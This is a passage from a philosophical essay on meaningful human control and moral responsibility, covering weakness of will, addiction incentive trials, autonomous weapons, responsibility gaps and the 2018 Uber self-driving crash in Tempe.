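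Estlund also describes a doctor who can't bring himself to work four extra hours a week to treat a dozen more patients, but who would do it for slightly more pay. Estlund would accept calling this an incapacity, though he notes, crediting Thomas Nagel, that it may simply be unwillingness. Unwillingness seems more accurate, because an incapacity should stop the doctor from working the extra hours for selfish reasons as well as moral ones, and he would work them for money.

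### Weakness and compulsion

The doctor is easier to classify than someone who wants to do the right thing, tries, and fails, because the doctor doesn't struggle. Michael Smith's *Rational Capacities* (2004) discusses a puzzle about people who do struggle, which Gary Watson published in 1977.

Watson described a woman who ought to refuse a drink, because it will leave her unfit to meet some of her obligations, but takes it. If she is reckless, she thinks the drink is worth the risk. If she is weak-willed, she thinks she should refuse but drinks anyway for lack of self-control. If she is compulsive, she also thinks she should refuse, but her desire to drink is irresistible. We blame the reckless and the weak-willed drinker, though for slightly different things, and we excuse the compulsive one.

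Watson doubted the obvious way to distinguish weakness from compulsion, which is to say that the weak-willed drinker could have resisted her desire and the compulsive drinker couldn't. If the weak-willed drinker thought she should resist and could have, it is puzzling that she didn't. She looks reckless if she decided that resisting wasn't worth the effort, and compulsive if she made every effort and failed.

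Saying that the compulsive drinker's desire is stronger doesn't help, because a desire is too strong only relative to someone's powers of resistance, and both women's desires were too strong for the powers they had that evening. A craving that one person easily resists may be too strong for another who has never learned to wait for anything.

Watson's own solution was to compare each drinker with a standard of ordinary self-control. Most people acquire the skills this takes as they grow up, and we expect one another to acquire and maintain them. A weak-willed person gives in to a desire that these skills would have overcome, while a compulsive person has a desire too strong to resist even with them. So a weak-willed person may be unable to resist at the time, but on Watson's account we can still hold her responsible if she could and should have developed better self-control.

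If Watson is right, weakness of will is a poor example of having an ability and not using it. On his view, the drinker's responsibility depends on the years in which she might have learned self-control, and she may already have lost meaningful control by the evening she drinks.

### Smith's three Johns

Smith wants to show that the weak-willed drinker could have resisted that very evening. He thinks the difference between lacking a capacity and failing to use it is crucial to responsibility, but that the idea of an unused capacity is surprisingly hard to explain. He therefore begins with a simpler kind of failure.

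During a philosophical argument, someone asks John a question he can't answer. In one version, Ignorant John goes home and learns the answer by reading some papers. In another, Blanking John is driving home when the answer comes to him, and he is annoyed with himself for not thinking of it at once. It seems that Blanking John could have answered at the time, but Ignorant John could not.

One might explain this by saying that the possible world in which Blanking John answers correctly is more like the actual world than the one in which Ignorant John does. Smith gives two counterexamples. In the first, a scientist has tampered with Blanking John's brain to make him blank, and removing the scientist might take a bigger change to the world than curing Ignorant John's ignorance. The second is Fluky John, who thinks of the answer out of nowhere and has no idea why. A tiny change in Ignorant John's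 brain might have produced the same fluke, but that wouldn't show that he could have answered.

Smith concludes that no single possibility can prove a capacity, which is evident only across "whole rafts of possibilities". If Blanking John could have answered, he would also have answered many similar questions, worded slightly differently or asked at slightly different times. The same structure in his mind must explain all these answers, since a separate lucky mechanism for each question wouldn't amount to understanding.

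Applying the test to the drinkers means considering what they would have done on many slightly different evenings. The weak-willed drinker might have refused if a friend had caught her eye, she had been less tired, or the barman had been slower to offer. The compulsive drinker would have drunk on nearly all of these evenings.

Smith's test is stricter than Fischer and Ravizza's weak reactivity, and it gives a more believable result for Fred, the agoraphobe who would leave his house only in a fire. Smith requires that an agent would act differently in a range of possible situations, and Fred would do so in only one.

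### Possibility and control

*Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame* (Hieronymi, 2007) raises a problem for Smith's test using the example of a heart attack. Suppose Hieronymi has a heart attack, but in most similar situations she would not have had one, because the structure of her cardiovascular system is sound. By Smith's standard, she had the capacity not to have a heart attack, even though it wasn't up to her whether she had one.

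Hieronymi thinks Smith's account of culpable failures makes the problem worse. Smith says we can sometimes explain why a person didn't use one capacity by pointing to another that she didn't use. For example, a drinker may have misjudged the risk because she failed to remember how the last such evening ended. But Smith accepts that these explanations run out, and that in the end we must say she "simply blanked", with any further explanation left to brain science. Hieronymi objects that a person could not have controlled a failure that is both unlikely and inexplicable.

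This is a good objection to treating the raft as a complete account of control, but it is less damaging if the test only has to show that someone had an ability. The drinker lifts the glass on purpose because she wants the drink, whereas nobody has a heart attack on purpose. Her intentional action and the raft of better evenings together are reasonable evidence that she could have refused, even if they don't explain why she didn't.

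A related approach compares abilities to dispositions such as fragility. A glass full of packing material is still fragile, although the packing would stop it from breaking. Likewise, one might say that Lehrer's man keeps his ability to take a red sweet and that his aversion merely masks it. Randolph Clarke objects that if something would prevent a person from acting, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to him, then it isn't up to him whether he exercises the ability. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster 2017) argues that such theories share some of the problems of the conditional analysis. Control depends on whether the man can use his ability now, and he can't.

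Hieronymi also objects to how Smith's test treats indifference. Someone who disregards other people on one unusual evening would have behaved better in most similar situations, so by Smith's test he had the capacity to do so. By the same test, someone who disregards them in every such situation lacked that capacity, so he has an excuse that the occasional offender does not. Hieronymi thinks this is backwards, because a stable disregard for others should affect our relations with a person more than a slip does.

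She explains this by saying that blame can mean two things. Blame as a kind of punishment is fair only when the person had an adequate opportunity to avoid it. Blame can also be the recognition that someone has not properly considered other people's interests, with the mistrust and resentment that follow. This second kind depends on what the person is actually like, not on what he might have done. She thinks it requires only the general abilities people need to have relationships at all, such as forming intentions and recognising others as conscious beings.

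She also doubts that moral demands should be limited to what each person can meet. People learn to sing or write well partly because someone expects more of them than they can yet do, and she sees no reason for morality to be different. She uses "the doctrine of original sin" to mean that people often grow up self-absorbed and petty but are still subject to demands they can't yet meet.

If Hieronymi is right, our blaming an indifferent man is weak evidence that he had meaningful control, because we might blame him whether or not he could have done better. We have to judge his control in some other way, such as by asking whether he would act if he had a different reason to. The man who doesn't care about his friend would go to the hospital if the friend wanted to repay a loan, while the woman with a horror of hospitals wouldn't go even for the money.

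This comparison tests only the man's reactivity. It doesn't show that he recognises any moral reason to go, since even the morally blind dam operator would respond to money.

### Small rewards in the treatment of addiction

Addiction is a common example of compulsion, so it matters how people with addictions respond when incentives change. Some clinics use a treatment called contingency management, which rewards patients each time a test shows they have not taken a drug.

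In 1994 the psychologist Stephen Higgins and colleagues reported a trial with 40 adults who were dependent on cocaine. Everyone received the same counselling for 24 weeks. During the first 12 weeks, half also earned a voucher, exchangeable for goods, for each urine sample without cocaine. The first voucher was worth $2.50, and the value rose with each further clean sample but returned to $2.50 after a positive one. A patient whose samples were all clean could earn just under $1,000. Of the patients with vouchers, 75% completed the 24 weeks, compared with 40% of the others. Continuous abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks for patients with vouchers and 6.0 weeks for the others.

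Nancy Petry and colleagues published a larger trial in 2005, with 415 people who used cocaine or other stimulants and attended ordinary outpatient clinics. Patients in one group could draw for prizes when their samples were clean. The prizes cost an average of $203 per person over 12 weeks. In that group, 18.7% stayed abstinent for all 12 weeks, compared with 4.9% of those who received only usual care.

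These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone with an addiction has an irresistible desire. A voucher for a few dollars would not stop a reflex or get Fred out of his house. For many of these patients, drug use was intentional behaviour that responded to fairly small changes in incentives.

The results do not show that every patient could have stopped. More than four in five of those offered prizes did not stay abstinent throughout, and we can't tell from the averages who was unable and who was unwilling. The patients had also come for treatment, so they may have been more ready to change than other users.

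It is also unclear whether responding to a voucher shows that someone could respond to a moral reason. People with addictions often have much weightier reasons to stop than a few dollars, such as their children's welfare, but keep using. Fischer and Ravizza would say that someone who can react to one reason to act differently can react to any, so patients who respond to vouchers could have responded to those weightier reasons too. But perhaps the vouchers made self-control easier because they were immediate and certain, while the benefit to a child is distant and a single lapse hardly seems to affect it. In that case, the vouchers gave patients an ability they had lacked or had only to a small degree. The trials can't decide between these explanations because they measured only patients' behavior, which doesn't show what they could have done without the vouchers.

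The safest conclusion is that addiction usually reduces reactivity without destroying it. Estlund similarly says of motivation in general that the right threats and incentives can often overcome what looks like an incapacity. He adds that not every effective incentive is acceptable, giving the example of cutting off thieves' hands.

### Does moral judgement always motivate?

So far the indifferent man has been someone who knows that he ought to visit his friend but doesn't care. According to motivational internalism, there may be no such person, because a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. On this view, if the man has no motivation at all to visit, he has not sincerely judged that he ought to, whatever he says.

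The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* attributes a very strong form of this view to R. M. Hare, who held, like Socrates, that nobody can genuinely and fully judge that he ought to do one thing and yet do another. If Hare is right, Watson's drinker cannot be weak-willed. Either she couldn't help drinking or she didn't fully believe that she should refuse. But most people seem to have acted against their own judgment at some time.

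Weaker forms say only that the judgement brings some motivation, which other desires may defeat, or that it does so in people who are thinking rationally. Smith defended a view of the second kind in *The Moral Problem* (1994). These forms allow for the weak-willed drinker, and for the man with the film as long as he feels some pull towards the hospital.

Externalists reply that a person can fully understand that an action is wrong and still feel no motivation to avoid it. They think motivation comes from a separate desire to do right, which most people have and some lack. They can also point to Andrew Solomon's depression, in which he apparently still judged that he should get up even though his motivation had collapsed. A weak internalist might answer that this judgement seems to have moved him a little, since he wept because he couldn't get up, or that his depression had interfered with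 his rationality.

Externalists hold that the indifferent man understands the moral reasons but lacks the desire to act on them. Internalists hold that when he calls an act wrong, he may only be reporting what other people call wrong. If so, his lack of motivation is a sign that something is missing from his moral understanding.

But internalism doesn't show that he is *unable* to make the judgement. Like JoJo, the dictator's son, he may never have thought about the matter, and meaningful control requires only the ability to make the judgement.

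One can look for signs of a real judgement in cases where acting on it takes almost no effort. An operator who is determined to release the water on time could still sound the siren first, which takes one second. If he does, he probably sees the campers' safety as some kind of reason, though he ranks it below watching television. If he knows the siren would save them but year after year doesn't bother to press the button, it becomes harder to believe that he sees their safety as a reason at all. This is still not proof, since malice or extreme laziness could produce the same behaviour.

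### Which kinds remove control

The strongest version of premise 1 is flawed because it treats all four people who stayed away from the hospital alike. Most of them had meaningful control of what they did.

Someone who is able to act morally keeps meaningful control even if they don't use that ability. The man with the film could have acted on a reason he recognised, and so could the dam operator who wanted to watch the match. Because of Watson's puzzle, we can rarely be certain of this about a particular evening. But the operator's restraint last summer is good evidence that he could have waited, and so is anything else that shows he would have waited in many similar situations.

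A person who can't bring herself to choose an action lacks meaningful control over it, even though she still has causal control, as Lehrer's example shows. To count as this kind of motivational incapacity, the obstacle must persist despite a wide range of reasons to act, including selfish ones. Fred's fear meets this condition, but the doctor's reluctance to work longer hours does not. Many addictions fall between the two, so the person has less control than others but still has some.

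People who are settled in their indifference to other people usually have meaningful control too, though this conclusion is less certain than the others. Someone who would act at once for his own benefit is able to act. If he also understands why other people matter, or could come to understand it, he has the abilities that meaningful control requires but doesn't care to use them. If he could never come to see other people's suffering as a reason to act, he lacks meaningful control because of that inability, which also explains his lack of motivation.

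Someone whose moral motivation is outweighed by another motive also keeps control. One woman might stay at work to earn a £500 bonus, and another because her manager will otherwise fine her £500. The money may motivate both equally, yet only the second seems to have any excuse. A loss of control therefore can't be what lessens her blame. More likely, she is less to blame because the manager had no right to make her choose between her money and her friend. A threat takes away control only when it frightens someone so badly that she can no longer weigh reasons or act on them, and then she is in the same position as the woman who dreads hospitals.

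## Control that supports blame and control that prevents harm

People who can act morally but don't care to still control what they do, so we can blame them for it. But this is little comfort to anyone they hurt. The campers below the dam want to know, before the evening release, that the operator will hold the water back if they are in its way, not just that he could.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted one concept to describe control that both avoids unreasonable risks and preserves human responsibility. One of their own examples suggests that these are different things.

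### The commander's unlawful attack

A military commander has an autonomous weapon that she knows cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict. She uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage, and she succeeds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that her weapon satisfies both of their conditions for meaningful human control. The tracing condition holds because she understands the weapon and her responsibility for it. They think the tracking condition holds too. The weapon does not respond to many morally important facts, but it responds to the ones she wants it to, and it carries out her reasons, although they are the wrong ones. They conclude that she is clearly culpable, both morally and legally.

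This is surely right about blame. The commander chose the weapon knowing its defects, so she can't use them as an excuse. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also expect tracing to ensure that there are people "capable and motivated" to prevent unwanted outcomes, not just someone to blame after an accident. She is capable of sparing civilians but not motivated to. If tracing requires moral motivation, she seems to fail the condition they say she meets.

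Perhaps the motivated person can be someone other than the commander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that such people exist somewhere along the chain of design and use, and a legal adviser might have wanted to stop the attack. But they mention no such person when they discuss the case, and an adviser whom the commander can overrule offers little protection.

Motivation is better read as the purpose of the tracing condition than as part of it, since the definition requires only understanding. People who know a weapon's limits and expect to answer for its effects usually take more care with it, so putting them in charge usually prevents harm. The commander is an exception because she meets the condition but defeats its purpose. This reading removes the contradiction, but it also means a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when the civilians near its target have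 no assurance that anyone will protect them.

### Two jobs for one concept

One could respond that we use the concept of meaningful control both to settle whether a person is open to blame for an outcome and to assure people that someone will prevent harm. The ability to respond to moral reasons is enough for blame, provided that the person knew what they were doing and had no excuse. Assurance also depends on whether the person is motivated to use that ability.

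Parents make this distinction when they hire a babysitter. If the sitter spends the evening on her phone and the child falls into the pool, she is to blame because she could have watched him. But when parents ask for references, they want to know that she will watch him, not that they will have someone to blame if she doesn't.

The commander example shows that someone can be to blame even when we have no assurance against harm. We can also have some assurance when no one is clearly to blame. Veluwenkamp (2022) imagines a definition on which a system is under meaningful human control if and only if it always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. Such a system might save many lives, but if it killed someone unjustly, we could not tell from the definition who was responsible.

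The proposal needs a qualification, because assurance does not always depend on *moral* motivation. If the babysitter watches the child only because there is a camera in the room, the child is just as well protected on most evenings. A fence round the pool protects the child whatever the sitter's motives. Moral motivation matters most when nobody is watching and something happens that no rule or fence was designed to prevent. The parents need a dependable source of protection, and a sitter who cares about the child is often the most flexible one.

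The two jobs also affect each other, since the prospect of blame can prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people have less incentive to be careful and skilful if they can legitimately avoid blame for what goes wrong. But they add that liability law does not reach risky behaviour that causes no provable harm, and that some companies can easily afford the fines. They therefore think that good professional conduct has to rest on people's own awareness of their responsibilities and their capacity and motivation to meet them.

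Veluwenkamp later proposed a similar division of a related concept, the responsibility gap, which traditionally means a situation in which nobody is responsible for harm that an artificial agent causes. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), he argues that this concept is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The first term recalls a distinction in his 2022 paper between whether anyone is responsible for a harm and whether we can know who is.

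### The active responsibility gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility that people may fail to have or to exercise when they work with AI:

- culpability: being open to blame for wrongdoing;
- moral accountability: the duty to explain one's reasons to other people, as a doctor should explain a diagnosis to a patient;
- public accountability: the duty of officials to explain their actions to a public forum, such as a parliament;
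- active responsibility: the duty to pursue good ends and prevent harm.

Active responsibility concerns what people should do in the future, while the other kinds of responsibility concern how people answer for what they have already done. An active responsibility gap exists when people who design, control or use a system are not aware enough of their moral obligations, or not able or motivated enough to fulfil them.

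One of their examples is a manager at an IT company. Because of her education or the business culture she grew up in, she sincerely believes her products benefit the public by making life more comfortable. She also believes it is not her job to limit the harm they may do to people's wellbeing, privacy or political freedom. Their other example is of soldiers with a new AI-based weapon. They know they must use it in line with international law, but they may still use it illegally because they lack technical training or have not yet learned to resist pressure from their superiors and surroundings.

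Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe the difference using terms from Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand. The manager has a gap in "obligation", because she does not recognise a duty she has. The soldiers have a gap in "virtue", the practical capacity and inclination to live up to norms they already accept.

The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Soldiers who already know the law of war might benefit from practising how to refuse an order, or from having someone outside the chain of command to call, but a lecture on the law would not help them. The manager needs to change her mind about what her job includes. She wants to benefit the public and thinks she is doing so, so she is not simply unmotivated. Her profession may be partly at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Udo Pesch, who argues that engineers often have no clear idea of their social role, and may see themselves as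 scientists, technicians or business people, with truth, innovation or market share as their goal.

However, "virtue" is too broad a category for questions of blame, because it combines people who can't resist pressure with people who don't try. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's discussion of self-driving cars has this problem. They imagine a case where the managers and designers have the technical capacity to avoid accidents but not the moral motivation, while the drivers have the motivation but not the skills. They say that nobody can legitimately be blamed for a crash, because no individual has all the relevant capacities.

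But the managers are in much the same position as the commander, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call clearly culpable. Both have the knowledge and power to prevent harm and don't care to. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also say elsewhere in the paper that a car company's manager is culpable for putting a vehicle on public roads while knowing that nobody could sufficiently predict its behaviour. It would be more consistent to say that the unmotivated managers are to blame for the crash. Their case is an active responsibility gap without a culpability gap.

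The table compares these people on the assumption that each of them ends up causing or allowing harm.

| | Able to prevent the harm | Moved to prevent it | Open to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander | yes | no | yes |
| The manager who sees no duty | yes | no | yes, unless she could not have known better |
| A soldier who gives in to pressure | depends on how strong the pressure is | yes, but not enough | less than the commander, and perhaps not at all |
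| The unskilled driver | no | yes | no, unless the lack of skill is the driver's own fault |

Someone choosing whom to put in charge would have reason to reject anyone who cannot or will not act morally, regardless of how much blame that person deserves.

### Control gaps and the duty of moral control

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) think philosophers have paid too much attention to missing blame and too little to missing control. They compare autonomous machines with organisations such as companies, universities and states, because people create both, and both can act in ways that no individual human decided on.

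Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish two kinds of agent. A minimal agent has states such as beliefs, desires or intentions and can reason, decide and act on its own. A moral agent can also recognise moral reasons and act on them, an ability they call "moral control". This is roughly what Fischer and Ravizza mean by guidance control, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want to stay neutral about the details. They mostly assume that organisations are moral agents and that autonomous machines are only minimal ones. A minimal agent can have causal control over what it does, but it lacks moral control.

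A control gap exists when an agent's actual causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate. "Emulate" applies to minimal agents, such as self-driving cars. A self-driving car can't care about a child in the road, but engineers can build it to brake as a caring driver would.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use risk to explain how much control an agent should have. A drunk driver is worse at noticing moral reasons and reacting to them in time, so he exposes other people to more risk than is morally acceptable. A sober and careful driver may also hit someone, perhaps because the sun is in her eyes. If she is not to blame, then the risk she posed was acceptable, even if the accident was terrible. They say that an agent has a control gap if and only if it poses morally unacceptable risks to others.

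The acceptable level may differ between kinds of agent. People get tired and distracted, and we forgive some of this as part of being human. We may be less willing to forgive similar flaws in a machine if they are not intrinsic to it.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also use this point to answer a criticism. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) had already argued that the real problem with such machines is unacceptable risk rather than an absence of blame. They say that MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke (2025), in *Responsibility before freedom*, take the account to imply that a machine is admissible as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than humans do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that it does not imply this, since the standard for machines may well be higher than the standard for people.

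The reply answers the objection as stated, but it leaves open how much higher the standard should be and who should set it. MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke also disagree with Veluwenkamp and Hindriks on a more basic point. They argue that no entity should have freedom of action unless it can recognise the same right in others and is subject to blame or punishment for undermining their rights. Autonomous machines don't meet these conditions, so a machine could be far safer than any human and still not qualify for freedom of action, whereas for Veluwenkamp and Hindriks a low enough risk closes the gap.

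Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that because control gaps are dangerous, there is a "duty of moral control", an obligation to avoid or close them. It is a second-order duty, meant to put an agent in a position to fulfil its other duties. Moral agents have this duty towards themselves. For machines and organisations, it also falls on "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers, managers and regulators. Van den Hoven described a similar duty in 1998, writing that users of a system are obliged to check whether it will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot, for example, should find out before take-off whether the collision-avoidance system would let him do what he should in an emergency.

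Enablers can breach the duty before anything goes wrong. If a water company leaves an operator who often panics alone at the dam, there is a control gap from his first shift, even if years pass without a flood. The company could close it in several ways. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four methods, which either increase an agent's moral control or reduce the amount it needs:

- secure moral agency, by giving the agent the abilities of a moral agent or restoring them to the proper level;
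- provide meaningful human control, so that operators understand a system and can intervene in it in light of the relevant reasons;
- add safety barriers, such as software that limits the financial risks a company's employees can take;
- restrict the circumstances in which the agent acts, for instance by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

The company might train the dam operator, give him a colleague, fit a lock that holds the gate down while anyone is in the channel, or close the campsite.

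The commander is a difficult case for this theory. She has no control gap by the original definition, because moral control is an ability and she has it, but she does have one by the test of risk, because she poses an unacceptable risk to civilians. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat the definition and the test as equivalent, but the two differ whenever someone can act well and doesn't want to.

They come close to this problem in a footnote. If engineers made a machine a full moral agent, they ask, could it have a weak or bad will, and "Should we be worried about killer robots after all?" They leave the question open. If the answer is yes, securing moral agency would make a machine able to do right without making it likely to. Barriers and restrictions avoid this weakness because they work whatever the agent wants. Emulation also avoids it, because a machine that successfully emulates moral control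 does hold back when it should, while a person who has moral control may choose not to.

### Reasons that exist and reasons that move people

The 2018 verdict on the commander depends on the claim that her weapon tracks her reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that "reason" is ambiguous. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts, which many philosophers understand as a belief together with a desire. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. People can also know the facts but be wrong about what counts as a reason, as Alida would be if she knew it was going to rain but didn't see that this was a reason to take an umbrella.

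Writers who try to turn the tracking condition into engineering requirements usually have in mind motivating reasons, or something close to them. Veluwenkamp quotes Calvert and colleagues, who use "reasons" for any factor that can motivate and explain human behaviour, such as intentions and plans.

He thinks this is a mistake, because the theories of responsibility behind the tracking condition concern normative reasons. His main example is a drug addict with an irresistible desire. She responds to her motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will provide one, but she can't respond to the fact that stopping would give her a better life. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, she would be in control of her drug use, and the theories would no longer distinguish her from anyone else. A system under meaningful human control must therefore track normative reasons.

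This argument reverses the 2018 verdict on the commander. Her weapon tracks her desire for an advantage and her belief that the attack will bring one. But civilian deaths are a strong normative reason against the attack, and neither she nor the weapon responds to it. The tracking condition therefore fails, and the attack is not under meaningful human control.

Some philosophers would object that a person's normative reasons always depend on what motivates her. A commander who cares nothing for civilians might then have no reason to spare them. Veluwenkamp replies that many people find it hard to accept that a thoroughly bad person has reason to change only if he already wants to. He adds that some defenders of the view appeal to the motivations everyone would share in ideal conditions. In that case, the weapon should track those motivations instead of the commander's actual ones.

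Even if the attack is outside meaningful human control, it would be absurd to conclude that the commander is not responsible for it. Another of Veluwenkamp's arguments suggests how to avoid that conclusion. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, imply that all normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. On such a theory, a child in the road gives the car's user, its designer and the regulator the same reason to want the car to stop. A car that responds to the child tracks all their reasons equally, so the tracking condition can't show which of them is responsible.

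Veluwenkamp considers three ways to deal with this:

- deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would rule out many moral theories;
- return to motivating reasons, which belong to particular people, but lose the support of the theories of responsibility;
- stop using the tracking condition to assign responsibility, and leave that to the tracing condition alone.

He finds the last option most plausible. The commander then counts as responsible because she meets the tracing condition, even though her weapon fails the tracking condition. This fits the proposal about two jobs well, since tracing identifies the people who must answer for a system and tracking gives some assurance about how it will behave. But it conflicts with Veluwenkamp's own definition, which says that a system is under an agent's meaningful human control if she has the kind of control that makes her morally responsible.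 By that definition, the commander has meaningful human control over a weapon that fails one of the necessary conditions for it, so he would have to revise either the definition or the conditions.

Normative tracking also implies that the weapon would be more firmly under the commander's control if it refused to carry out the attack than if it obeyed, because it would track the normative reasons better. That is a strange conclusion, even though such a weapon may be good to have. Engineers would first have to decide what the normative reasons are before they could build it, and they can be wrong about this too.

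### When reasons do not settle what to do

Sometimes the normative reasons do not determine what a system should do, even if it tracks them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski 2025) argues that such cases make both the tracking and the tracing conditions harder to meet.

Philosophers call the options in some of these cases incommensurable. *The Hardness of the Practical Might* (Tenenbaum 2024) explains the small-improvement argument, which is usually used to introduce the idea. Suppose the dam is dangerously full after a storm, and the operator must send the water through either an old orchard or an empty chapel. He has thought carefully and does not judge either choice to be better. If the two were equal, a small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But if he learns that one row of apple trees would survive the flooding, he may still have no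 view about which choice is better. The options are then not equal, and neither is better.

This makes it difficult to tell whether a system tracks reasons. An automatic gate would be consistent with the reasons whether it flooded the orchard or the chapel. If it always flooded the orchard, the explanation might be a number that a programmer typed in years ago without thinking of orchards. Tracing also becomes harder. The person in charge might understand the equipment and accept responsibility for it, but be unable to tell the orchard's owner why the water went there, because nobody chose to flood the orchard.

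Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents can't recognise such cases because their designers build them as optimisers. In Wang's view, an agent that uses multi-objective optimisation is structurally unable to identify incommensurable options. Wang also thinks keeping a human in the loop is not a sufficient remedy in many settings. One reason to agree is that a person who steps in only when the system reports a hard choice will never step in if the system doesn't notice any.

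Better motivation would not solve the problem, since two operators who cared equally about the valley might choose differently. We can reasonably ask only that each operator rule out the clearly wrong options, such as flooding an occupied campsite, and take responsibility for choosing among the rest. The commander can't defend herself by saying that her reasons were balanced in this way. Military advantage and civilian lives may be hard to compare in some cases, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stipulate that her attack is unlawful and her reasons are wrong.

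### Competent wrongdoing

Veluwenkamp's reading of the tracking condition and the strongest version of premise 1 both make moral success, or at least moral motivation, part of meaningful control. One objection is that this leaves no term for the control a competent wrongdoer has. A man who defrauds pensioners for ten years might choose his victims carefully, change his story when they become suspicious, and be able to stop whenever he liked. If we say he lacks meaningful control because he has no moral motivation, we put him in the same category as a toddler or a man with delusions.

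The term "causal control" doesn't distinguish the fraudster from a toddler, who also has causal control over what she does. The fraudster understands the reasons against his conduct and could act on them, but doesn't. We could also call him "wicked", but saying that he lacked meaningful control would still give him an excuse and suggest the wrong remedy. People who can't respond to moral reasons may need training, treatment or better equipment, but the fraudster would only use more training to become better at fraud.

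When a commander attacks civilians, she controls the weapon, but neither she nor the weapon is under the control of the public or of the legislators who made the law she breaks. That is why something seems to be out of control, and why it is tempting to think that control must include good motives.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory allows this answer. In their theory, the relevant reasons can be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers as well as those of the system's user, and they say that deciding whose reasons are relevant is a moral question. They find that the commander's weapon meets the tracking condition because they treat her as the relevant agent. If the legislators were the relevant agents, the weapon would fail the condition, but this would not imply that the commander lacked control of anything.

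It therefore seems best to make meaningful control depend on ability, and to treat motivation as a separate requirement for people in positions of trust. Sterz and colleagues similarly count a racist overseer as responsible but not effective. The strongest version of premise 1 is much more reasonable as advice about whom to put in charge of a dam or a weapon than as a claim about responsibility, though a good lock on the gate may sometimes protect the campers more than a better operator would.

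## People who supervise automated systems

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three ways people supervise automated systems. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person "over the loop" sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance.

Someone on the loop has causal control mostly because she can prevent outcomes. While the machine works well, she does nothing, and an observer can't tell whether she is ready to act. If she then fails to stop an accident, it can be hard to tell whether she couldn't stop it or didn't try.

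### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), this was the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the system and take over in an emergency.

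The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | approaches at about 45 mph | looks down |
| 5.6 | detects Herzberg | is looking down |
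| 3.9 | leaves a curve, which brings Herzberg into a driver's normal field of view | is looking down |
| 1.2 | registers that a collision is imminent, but holds back from braking | looks up about a fifth of a second later |
| 0.2 | sounds an alert and begins to slow gradually | is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | is travelling at about 39 mph | starts to steer left |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. With each change, the system discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. The engineers had also made it wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm and to give the operator time to take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second,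 the system did not brake hard. Preventing a crash in an emergency like this one therefore depended on Vasquez.

The driver had causal control of the car, since she could brake or steer at any time. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system had alerted her that it was disengaging, and three seconds later she had taken control. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The investigators ruled out fatigue, drugs and alcohol as factors in her driving. They calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

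But Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put low down in the centre of the car. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking towards it. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told the police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". She told the investigators that she had put her phone in her purse and was using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let operators make notes about events, but the tablet had recorded no such activity.

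### Complacency and choice

The NTSB investigators linked Vasquez's behaviour to automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less well than they should, typically because it rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Researchers have also found complacency in air traffic control, simulated industrial plants and aviation crashes. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can make its overseer less likely to notice when it goes wrong.

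The investigators called Vasquez's 26.5-second look a clear example of "deliberate engagement in visual distraction", but they also called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Both descriptions can be true. If a shopkeeper leaves the till open every night, someone will predictably steal from it, but the thief still chooses to. Similarly, we can expect some safety drivers to stop watching the road without concluding that any of them is unable to watch it.

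There is good evidence that Vasquez could have done her job. She put her phone in place before the drive began, and the show started a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that trip can't explain why she started watching, though boredom on earlier trips may have led her into the habit. She would probably have put the phone away if her supervisor had been sitting next to her. This suggests that she, like the man who would visit his friend in hospital if there were money in it, was able to act and didn't.

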